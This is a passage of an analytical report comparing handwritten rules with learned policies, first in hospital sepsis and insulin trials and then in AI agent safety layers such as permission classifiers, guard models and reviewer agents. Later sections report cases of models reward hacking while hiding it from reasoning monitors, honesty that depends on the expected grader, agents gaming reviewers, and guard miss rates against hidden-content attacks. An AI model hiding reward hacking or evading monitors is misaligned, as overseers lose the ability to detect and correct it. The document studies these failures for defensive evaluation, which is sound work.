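*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial of a learned alert with 15,965 hospital patients. A model analysed heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome, which is good evidence for this alert but doesn't show whether a sepsis alert will work.

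### A reinforcement learning policy for insulin

Alerts leave the choice of treatment to staff. Policies that recommend treatments have rarely been used with patients, and the earlier review of 50 offline RL studies found only three prospective trials. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a policy that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

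The researchers built the system from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One model learned to predict how a patient's blood glucose would change after a dose. A second model, the policy, was trained on patients simulated by the first and rewarded for good glucose control. It was also trained to imitate doctors' doses, which kept its recommendations within the range doctors usually prescribe.

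The researchers then moved towards real treatment in four steps:

1. They compared the policy's doses with an expert panel's for 40 past patients. The average difference was 1.18 units of insulin for the policy, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. They showed experts the policy's plans and the treating doctors' plans for 45 patients at another hospital, without saying which was which. The experts preferred the policy's plan in about 65% of comparisons.
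3. They had specialists judge its advice at the bedside for 20 current patients. At a second review at least two weeks later, the specialists adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than at the first.
4. They used it to guide the treatment of 16 patients for five days, with doctors able to reject any dose. The doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations.

Between the first and last 24 hours of treatment, the patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share of time with glucose too low barely changed (1.2% to 1.3%). No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

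The trial had no control group, so it can't show that the policy was better than the doctors or a written dosing rule. These patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and ordinary insulin treatment by a specialist would also have lowered it. Doctors used the policy on the 16 patients without obvious harm, but that is too few patients to reveal rare dangers.

The trial was feasible partly because staff measured glucose seven times a day, so a poor dose would show up within hours, in time to correct the next one. The target was also a number that everyone could check, such as below 10 mmol/L after meals, and a doctor could stop a bad recommendation before it reached the patient. Doctors can check recommendations for sepsis treatment too, but survival at 90 days gives only one late result per patient, which is hard to trace to a single dose. However, lower glucose over five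 days doesn't prove that patients will have fewer complications years later.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes another RL trial, in which a policy chose text messages to encourage people with diabetes to take their medicine. This trial had even less need of a doctor's check, because a badly chosen message was unlikely to hurt anyone. Electronic pill bottles measured whether people took their medicine. The trial had a control group, but the researchers say a future trial should compare the policy with non-personalised messages. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the RL adds to simply sending reminders.

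### Is there a double standard?

The objection is largely right that handwritten alerts spread with little evidence from randomised trials. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found 22 studies of alerts in emergency departments, only one of which was a randomised trial. The American hospital's committee cut short a trial of its own rule to use the rule more widely. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that guideline writers should reconsider recommending sepsis screening, because the randomised evidence didn't support it.

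But hospitals were just as lenient with learned sepsis alerts. Hundreds installed the first version of Epic's model before outside researchers had properly tested it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* looked at 11 studies of learned alerts, and only three measured what happened to care or patients in real use.

At least one handwritten rule has now also had a serious test. In SCREEN, 9,693 patients triggered an alert, visible or hidden, more than three times as many as all the patients in the five randomised trials of learned sepsis alerts described above. The result supports the qSOFA alert together with its training and response plan. It is not evidence for a SIRS alert at another hospital, or for handwritten rules in general.

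A defender of rules could reply that even an untested rule has advantages, because people can inspect it, they know how it fails, and staff have adapted to it. The trials support some of these claims more than others.

Anyone can read the three qSOFA items and work out exactly when the alert will fire, which helps in finding faults. People can't inspect a learned model with hundreds of inputs in the same way. But reading a rule doesn't show how staff will respond or what will happen to patients. It took trials to find that one rule came with more *C. difficile* infections and the other left antibiotic orders unchanged, so we know about a rule's failures only to the extent that someone has looked for them.

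The evidence on adaptation is better. Honeyford and colleagues also interviewed staff and found that alerts worked better when clinicians were used to similar technology, an emergency outreach team was available day and night, and the alert didn't compete with several others. A hospital that replaces a familiar rule could lose some of the benefit of familiarity. But staff can adapt to a learned tool. The specialists in Shanghai accepted more of the policy's advice at the second review, and nurses in San Diego dismissed only about 6% of COMPOSER's alerts without a response, a share that changed little over five months. Familiarity with a rule is therefore a weak reason to keep it forever, though it is a reason to plan the transition carefully.

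None of the sepsis trials described here randomised patients to a handwritten or a learned alert and compared their outcomes. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where TREWS followed a rule-based alert, so the two could have been compared there, but the 2022 study compared patients within TREWS instead. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* offers an indirect comparison. The risk of death was 0.56 times that of usual care with learned alerts and 0.73 times with rule-based ones. But 30 of its 36 studies weren't randomised, and the two kinds of alert ran in different hospitals, so the gap may have little to do with the algorithms.

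The choice of comparison group could reverse a hospital's decision. Suppose 1,000 patients would die without an alert, 850 with the current rule, and 900 with a learned tool. A trial of the tool against no alert would correctly show a 10% reduction in deaths, but a hospital that replaced its rule because of that result would have 50 more deaths.

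## Do the clinical lessons apply to AI safety rules?

Most of the clinical lessons apply to AI safety rules. Guard models lose accuracy on unfamiliar cases, as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did, and in one live test a guard with a good offline score barely changed what an agent did. One problem is worse for AI, because a model can adapt during training to whatever evaluates it. But testing is easier than with patients, because developers can run the same agent on the same task with and without a safety layer.

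### Where a safety layer can step in

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project and share the result with colleagues. The agent reads files and web pages, writes text, runs commands and sometimes asks for access it doesn't have. A safety layer can step in at each of these points, or stop the whole session:

| Point | What the layer checks | Typical handwritten rule |
|---|---|---|
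| Input | The user's request, and any files or web pages the agent reads | Reject pages from sites that are not on an approved list |
| Output | Text the agent is about to send | Hold back any message that contains a string in the format of a password |
| Tool call | A command, before it runs | Block deletions outside the working folder |
| Permission | A request for access beyond the agent's normal limits | Ask a person before any payment |
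| Shutdown | The session so far | Stop after three blocked actions in a row |

Rules like these take little compute, are predictable, and can be read by anyone. Their weakness is that they are based on the form of an action, not on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. A rule against all such deletions would also block them for users who had asked for them.

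Strict rules also tempt people to weaken them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written their own rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A learned tool could therefore look good only because the rules people actually use are loose, just as a sepsis model looks good beside a weak handwritten score.

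### Classifiers that replace approval prompts

Guard models can take over some of these decisions. *UniGuard* (2026) compares several kinds. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classify a user's prompt or an AI system's answer. Others examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, or check text against a written policy.

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now offer learned replacements for the prompts that ask a user to approve an action. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, an action passes through up to three steps:

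1. Written rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as searching files, along with narrow exceptions that the user has set.
2. Another written rule allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
3. A classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a general language model with written instructions. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the system. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, and uses step-by-step reasoning to check that decision only if it was to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude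 Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode is only partly a learned policy. A trained classifier interprets its instructions, which include more than 20 handwritten rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or turning off logging. The AI Clinician's developers fitted its recommendations to patient survival, but Anthropic doesn't describe fitting the classifier's decisions to recorded harm.

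OpenAI's version is called Auto-review. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits its access to files and the network. When the agent asks to do something outside those limits, a second agent approves or refuses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the sandbox and its limits stay in place, so the reviewer replaces only the person who would otherwise approve or refuse requests.

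Outside researchers have also tested auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the study's counts for 253 actions across 128 scenarios. The table lists them alongside the companies' own figures.

| Tool and tester | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
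|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review, OpenAI | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
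| Auto-review, OpenAI | Artificial cases of agents going too far | 9.7% | – |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes. But 17% of 52 actions is only nine, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's quick stage on these cases and used them to decide what information the classifier should see, so the miss rate on new cases of the same kind could be higher.

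OpenAI used artificial cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Its false-alarm figure has a different weakness because it relies on users' approvals being correct. Users approve almost everything, so some of the refused 0.9% may have been correctly refused. The comparison of language models with doctors' triage levels had the same problem.

The 81% is consistent with the 17% because the researchers chose cases where the right answer was hard to infer. The study's counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because the written rules in steps 1 and 2 had already let them through. Among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

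When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if few harmless actions are blocked. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and Anthropic's first two figures hold. Out of 100,000 actions, auto mode would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about 17% of its blocks would be correct. That is close to the positive predictive value in this report's first sepsis example. But each false alarm is much less disruptive here, since the agent usually just tries something else, whereas a false sepsis alert can send a nurse to a bedside.

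### Guard models on unfamiliar cases

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, including 145 written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts than on those from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 percentage points.

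Young suspects that some developers had trained their models on the public prompts. If so, the high scores come partly from the weakest kind of test, in which models are tested on prompts they were trained on. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations, but this difference explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if it judged every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones to reach 91.0% overall.

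Guards for agents show a similar pattern. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer, which people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. A guard called DeAction had scored 84% on the benchmark its developers published with it. With the same underlying language model, it scored 58% on the new actions and caught only 21% of the unsafe ones. Part of the drop may reflect different labels, since the original benchmark mainly classified actions as aligned with the task or not.

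Many guard models were trained on single prompts and short conversations, while an agent's record can run to dozens of steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) suggests this distribution shift as one reason specialised guards did worse than general-purpose models on three sets of agent records. In *BraveGuard* (2026), existing guard models averaged 38.8% accuracy on records from an agent running on GPT-5.5, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Guards retrained on records of this kind averaged 82.4%. One of them also scored 86.4% on a separate benchmark with a different format, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of its training records.

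Developers can also repair a guard without retraining it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the files and servers it was protecting. Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

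A higher score doesn't guarantee safer agents, however. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took their best guard, a prompted version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 79.9% accuracy, and let it block a live agent's actions in 45 tasks. Each task contained a hazard that the instructions didn't mention. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history, which also contains other entries that the agent should keep.

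| Result | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Task completed unsafely | 17 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Guard ended the task | – | 2 of 45 |

The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The results were mixed because it correctly judged only half of the actions from tasks with added hazards. Its average accuracy hid this weakness because it judged every action from ordinary tasks correctly. Similarly, Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis model beat doctors on average but lost its advantage in complex cases. The trial had only 45 tasks, so it can't rule out a larger benefit, and newer models may recognise more of the hazards.

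### Reinforcement learning and the missing comparison

Several recent guards were trained with RL, but most of them are closer to a prediction model than to the AI Clinician. *GSPR* (2025), *ToolSafe* (2026), *StepGuard* (2026) and *MobileGrail* (2026) all use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The guard produces several answers to the same case, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The strength of each push is roughly:

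(reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers get a push of +1 and the bad ones get −1. If all four earn the same score, there is no push, so the guard learns only from cases where the scores differ.

The reward is the designers' statement of which mistakes matter. *MobileGrail* trains a guard for agents that operate phones. The guard gives both a verdict (safe or unsafe) and a decision (allow or block):

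| Step | Unsafe, block | Safe, block | Unsafe, allow | Safe, allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to commit a harmful action | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| The matching step in a harmless version of the task | −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The designers multiply the second row by 1.5, so a confident false alarm weighs more than a confident miss. That stops the guard from scoring well by blocking everything, but a bank might want misses to weigh more. *StepGuard*, which checks each tool call before it runs, instead gives larger training updates to whichever class, safe or unsafe, is rarer or has the lower accuracy.

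In these systems, the reward mostly measures agreement with a label. This avoids the confounding that affected the sepsis policies, because nobody has to infer from old records whether an intervention caused a good result. But a guard trained this way will also learn any mistakes in the labels, and a correct label doesn't show that blocking the action would have led to a better outcome.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) comes closer to an RL intervention policy. Its guard learns to reach a goal over a sequence of steps while avoiding failure, so it can steer towards a safe result instead of only refusing. The researchers trained it in simulated settings, including driving.

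Neither company's account describes using RL to train its classifier for approval decisions. No published study appears to compare any of these systems in live use with the handwritten rules it would replace. The live comparisons are with human approval or with no guard.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

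This is strong evidence that auto mode beats an inattentive person at spotting obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with programmers who could lose their own files, since the testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

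In a study that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tested both companies' tools with attacks hidden in web pages and other content. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so ordinary written limits may explain part of the improvement. For Anthropic's models, the rate was 0.09% without auto mode and zero with it. The classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, much as the Copenhagen alerts added little when dispatchers would have recognised the cardiac arrest anyway.

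Adoption has nevertheless been quick, as it was with Epic's first sepsis model. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

### Which hospital problems recur

Blocked actions have no recorded outcome, so logs from a strict rule lack the overlap needed to score a more permissive policy. Logs from human approval leave a smaller gap, because users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code and the results of those actions can be observed. But the unobserved 3% probably include many of the most dangerous requests. Some harm from approved actions also never reaches the log, for example if someone misuses a leaked password months later.

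The cases also change whenever developers release a new agent. COVID-19 caused a similar distribution shift in hospitals, but developers cause this one on purpose, several times a year. Anthropic built auto mode around examples of mistakes by its earlier models, and by July 2026 Trajectory Labs was testing it with three newer ones. In *BraveGuard*, guards' results varied with the language model running the agent. A stronger agent may make fewer crude mistakes and more subtle ones, so a guard's miss rate could rise even as the number of dangerous actions falls.

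The guard changes too. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, and Anthropic warned that the update could change those results. Any result therefore applies to a specific version of the guard paired with a specific version of the agent.

The third familiar problem is people's attention. In Copenhagen, dispatchers often disregarded alerts that were usually false. Programmers approve dangerous commands for a similar reason, since nearly every permission prompt they see is harmless. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

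People don't treat every request this way, though. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that users will read a request that is rare and important to their work. A developer could therefore improve human review by asking less often. OpenAI made a related choice for a code review tool, letting it catch slightly fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, because users bypass safeguards that are noisy or slow.

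A policy that acts alone avoids the attention problem, and in Anthropic's experiment human review would have added little. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. But those commands were clearly dangerous. A person's judgement should matter more in ambiguous cases, where the user knows what they meant and the classifier can only infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

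### When the monitored model adapts

A sepsis model's predictions can change how staff treat patients, but sepsis doesn't adapt to avoid detection by the model. Training a language model with RL makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a monitor's judgement affects that reward, the language model can earn more by no longer showing the signs the monitor looks for.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a case in which this seems to have happened. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its answers. A shortcut here means *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

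| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 of them unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them unmentioned. A monitor that counted suspicious words would show a 61% improvement, even though the model took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking in the solutions, not confirmed cases. But the general pattern matches the radiotherapy example, where a model's measured accuracy improved while more patients died.

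The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run that had no penalty on written reasoning, in which the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

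A model can also learn to care about the grader's preferences in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run, before any safety training. They used four steps:

1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy got documents that implied the reverse.
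3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

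The later version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. But the fall to 9% suggests that the later model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 other sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the products people use.

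Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in live use as a kind of grader. An agent trained alongside a learned intervention policy could therefore learn what the policy allows instead of what the agent's developers want. The two would differ only in cases the policy gets wrong. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

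This kind of adaptation requires feedback, so an agent can't learn from a guard's decisions in training if they never affect that training. But keeping the two separate is harder than it sounds. A developer who trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one that triggers the fewest alerts is also selecting for behaviour the guard misses, much as choosing the best of 500 sepsis policies can favour one that benefits from a flaw in the scoring method.

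Handwritten rules face the same pressure. If a rule bans one deletion command, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to use another. But people can read the rule and work out what it still allows, whereas they have to test a guard model to find its blind spots. A firm limit, such as a sandbox without network access, also holds even if the agent has learned to look harmless.

An agent's ability to adapt within a session can be useful. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. But the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a refusal as one more obstacle, so they also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer, and Codex stops after repeated refusals.

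### What is easier to test with agents

Unlike a patient, an agent can face the same situation twice under different policies. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran the same 45 tasks with and without their guard, then checked files, permissions and settings to see what the agent had changed. They could therefore identify the one task where the guard improved the result and the one where it made the result worse. A randomised trial can't show which individual patients a treatment helped or harmed.

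Replay can also show what a blocked action would have done. A developer can copy the files, run a blocked deletion on the copy and see what breaks. Because the developer observes the result directly, they need neither an importance weight nor an estimate of what a user would have approved.

Researchers already use several forms of replay. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in the same test environment, changing only the approval step. It undoes any command that the system blocks, then gives the agent the reason and lets it continue, for up to 60 steps. *MobileGrail* replays each task up to the step used for training, with the current version of the guard, so the guard learns from situations that its own earlier decisions produced. This addresses one cause of distribution shift in offline RL.

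Other tests that take hospitals months are also easy to run on AI agents. To test a new guard silently, developers need only give it a copy of the agent's actions to score while the old rules remain in force. Software can also randomly assign each new session to one policy or the other. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions would have been much more convincing if Anthropic had randomly chosen who used auto mode.

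Replays have their own sources of error. An agent may choose different actions when it repeats a task, so a difference of one or two runs out of 45 could be luck. Running each task many times would reduce that problem. Replays can also be inaccurate because a sandbox can reproduce a folder of files but can only simulate a bank, a customer or a colleague who acts on an email. When an agent's actions affect other people, replay is closer to the insulin simulator than to a trial on patients, and its results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

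## How much data would show that a learned policy is as safe as the rule?

Showing that a guard model misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions requires testing it on about 300 dangerous actions without a single miss. Comparing it with the existing rule usually takes more, from several hundred to many thousands, depending on how small a difference matters and whether both policies judge the same cases. Some methods can guarantee an improvement over the rule from past data alone, but the guarantee applies to average reward and depends on assumptions that often fail for AI agents.

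### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a guard model judges n independent dangerous actions and blocks them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The second line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

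If an agent system performs a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it produces 10 dangerous actions a day, so collecting 300 would take 30 days. If the guard blocks all 300, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but it could still let through a dangerous action about every ten days.

A good guard can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of blocking all 300. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer can allow for a few misses by collecting more cases:

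| Misses | Dangerous actions needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 470 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 780 |

Only dangerous actions count towards n. Running a guard for 10,000 actions without an accident is almost no evidence that it is safe, because there is a 90% chance that none of those actions was dangerous. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 actions came from 30 sessions, and the agent tried the same deletion ten times in each session, n is closer to 30 and the upper bound is about 10%.

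The hardest part is finding the misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. At a 1% miss rate, the agent system would have about three misses among the month's 30 million actions. Someone who checked 100,000 randomly chosen allowed actions would have a 99% chance of finding none of the misses.

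### Comparing two miss rates

A low miss rate doesn't show that the guard is as good as the rule, which has a miss rate of its own. Suppose the rule misses 5% of dangerous actions and the learned policy misses 3%. If each policy handles different cases, the number of dangerous cases needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The trial needs 3,000 dangerous actions across the two policies. Collecting them would take 300 days of traffic in the example, and the agent would probably be out of date before the trial ended.

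Letting both policies judge the same actions is much cheaper. Cases that both policies block, or both miss, don't affect the difference between them, so only the disagreements matter. The number of cases needed then depends on how much the misses overlap:

| Overlap | Only the rule misses | Only the learned policy misses | Dangerous cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated | 4.85% | 2.85% | 1,500 |
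| Both miss the same 2% | 3% | 1% | 780 |
| The rule misses everything the learned policy misses | 2% | 0% | 390 |

Even in the first row, the total is half of what separate groups need. Reviewers can also save work by examining only the actions the policies disagree on. But this design compares only the policies' verdicts, not their results, because it can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

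Anthropic's test of auto mode on 1,000 artificial data leaks is a real example of such overlap. According to a summary by the website gu-log (2026), the classifier's quick first stage alone missed 1.8% of the leaks, while the full system missed 5.7%. The second stage reviews only what the first one blocks, so the full system missed every leak that the first stage missed, plus 39 more. Because all 39 disagreements went the same way, the first stage alone clearly catches more leaks. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the second stage cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%.

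Planted cases like these leaks also spare developers the wait for real ones, since thousands can be run in a day. But they may not resemble real cases. Auto mode's 17% miss rate on Anthropic's real cases was three times its rate on the planted leaks. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only 52 real cases, and the two sets contained different kinds of danger. A large planted set gives a precise miss rate only for the dangers its designers thought of.

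### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer may want to replace a rule because the learned policy interrupts less work, even if it is no safer. They then have to show that the policy isn't much more dangerous than the rule. A *non-inferiority* trial tests this against a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate that people will accept. The learned policy passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

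People should choose the margin before the trial, based on the harm it would permit. In the agent example, a margin of one percentage point allows about 37 additional missed actions a year. The developer has to argue that fewer interruptions justify those misses. The margin must also be well below the rule's own benefit. If a rule stops only 4% of the dangerous actions that would otherwise go ahead, a policy that stops none of them could pass with a margin of 4 points.

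Small margins are expensive. If both policies really miss 5% of dangerous actions, a trial with separate groups and 80% power needs these numbers:

| Margin | Dangerous cases per policy |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 830 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,900 |
| 1 percentage point | 7,500 |

The last row would take more than four years of traffic in the example. A better policy can pass sooner. If its true miss rate is 3%, about 670 cases per policy are enough for a margin of one point. Five replacements in a row could each be almost a point worse than the one before and still pass. Comparing each new policy with the original rule prevents these losses from adding up.

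An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference is much weaker evidence. Suppose each policy faces 100 dangerous actions, and the rule misses 5 while the learned policy misses 10. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.18), but the 95% confidence interval runs from the learned policy being 2 percentage points better to 12 points worse. A developer could report "no significant difference" even though the learned policy missed twice as many. Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference, so treating this result as proof of safety would reward developers for testing less.

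A record with no bad outcomes may not be enough to show that one policy is safer than another. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives an example in which one group has no bad outcomes among 20 people and the other has 2 among 20. By one method, the 95% interval for the ratio of the first group's risk to the second's runs from 0.04 to 2.96, so the first group could have almost three times the risk. With none in 100 against 10 in 100, the interval is 0.01 to 0.69, which favours the first group.

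### What the average reward hides

Reinforcement learning optimises average reward, and a rare disaster barely changes an average unless the reward gives it a large penalty. The table shows two invented policies over 100,000 actions, one of which is dangerous:

| | Rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 1,000 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions missed, on average | 0.05 | 0.20 |
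| Total cost if every error costs 1 | 1,000.05 | 400.20 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 |

If every error counts equally, the learned policy looks 60% better, although it misses four times as many dangerous actions. The two policies are equally good when one miss is as bad as 4,000 needless blocks (600 fewer blocks ÷ 0.15 more misses). A developer who can't say exactly how bad a miss is can at least ask whether a typical one is worse than 4,000 needless blocks.

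Misses also differ in severity. A deleted draft may take an hour to redo, while a leaked customer database can't be recalled. An evaluation can account for this by sorting dangerous actions into classes, multiplying the number of misses in each class by a weight for its severity, and adding up the results. But in a single total, avoiding many small annoyances can still offset a catastrophe, so the worst class needs a separate limit on its miss rate.

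If one dangerous action in 100 belongs to the worst class, the example system produces one such action every ten days, and collecting the 300 needed to prove that the policy meets this limit would take more than eight years. Developers therefore have to rely on planted cases for this class, or on a fixed limit that holds whatever the learned policy decides.

A policy can also achieve a high average for a bad reason. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy on a simulation built from about 17,000 sepsis patient records. The policy reached the highest survival rate possible in that simulation, but it chose doses mainly from the patient's earlier doses rather than from changes in the patient's condition. Gross found this by removing inputs and checking how the policy's behaviour changed, and warns that the policy might fail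 outside the training data.

### Guaranteeing an improvement from past data

Two families of methods try to avoid a lengthy live trial by proving from old records that a new policy is at least as good as the current one. Below, ρ(π) is the average total reward of policy π, and δ is the chance of error that the user accepts.

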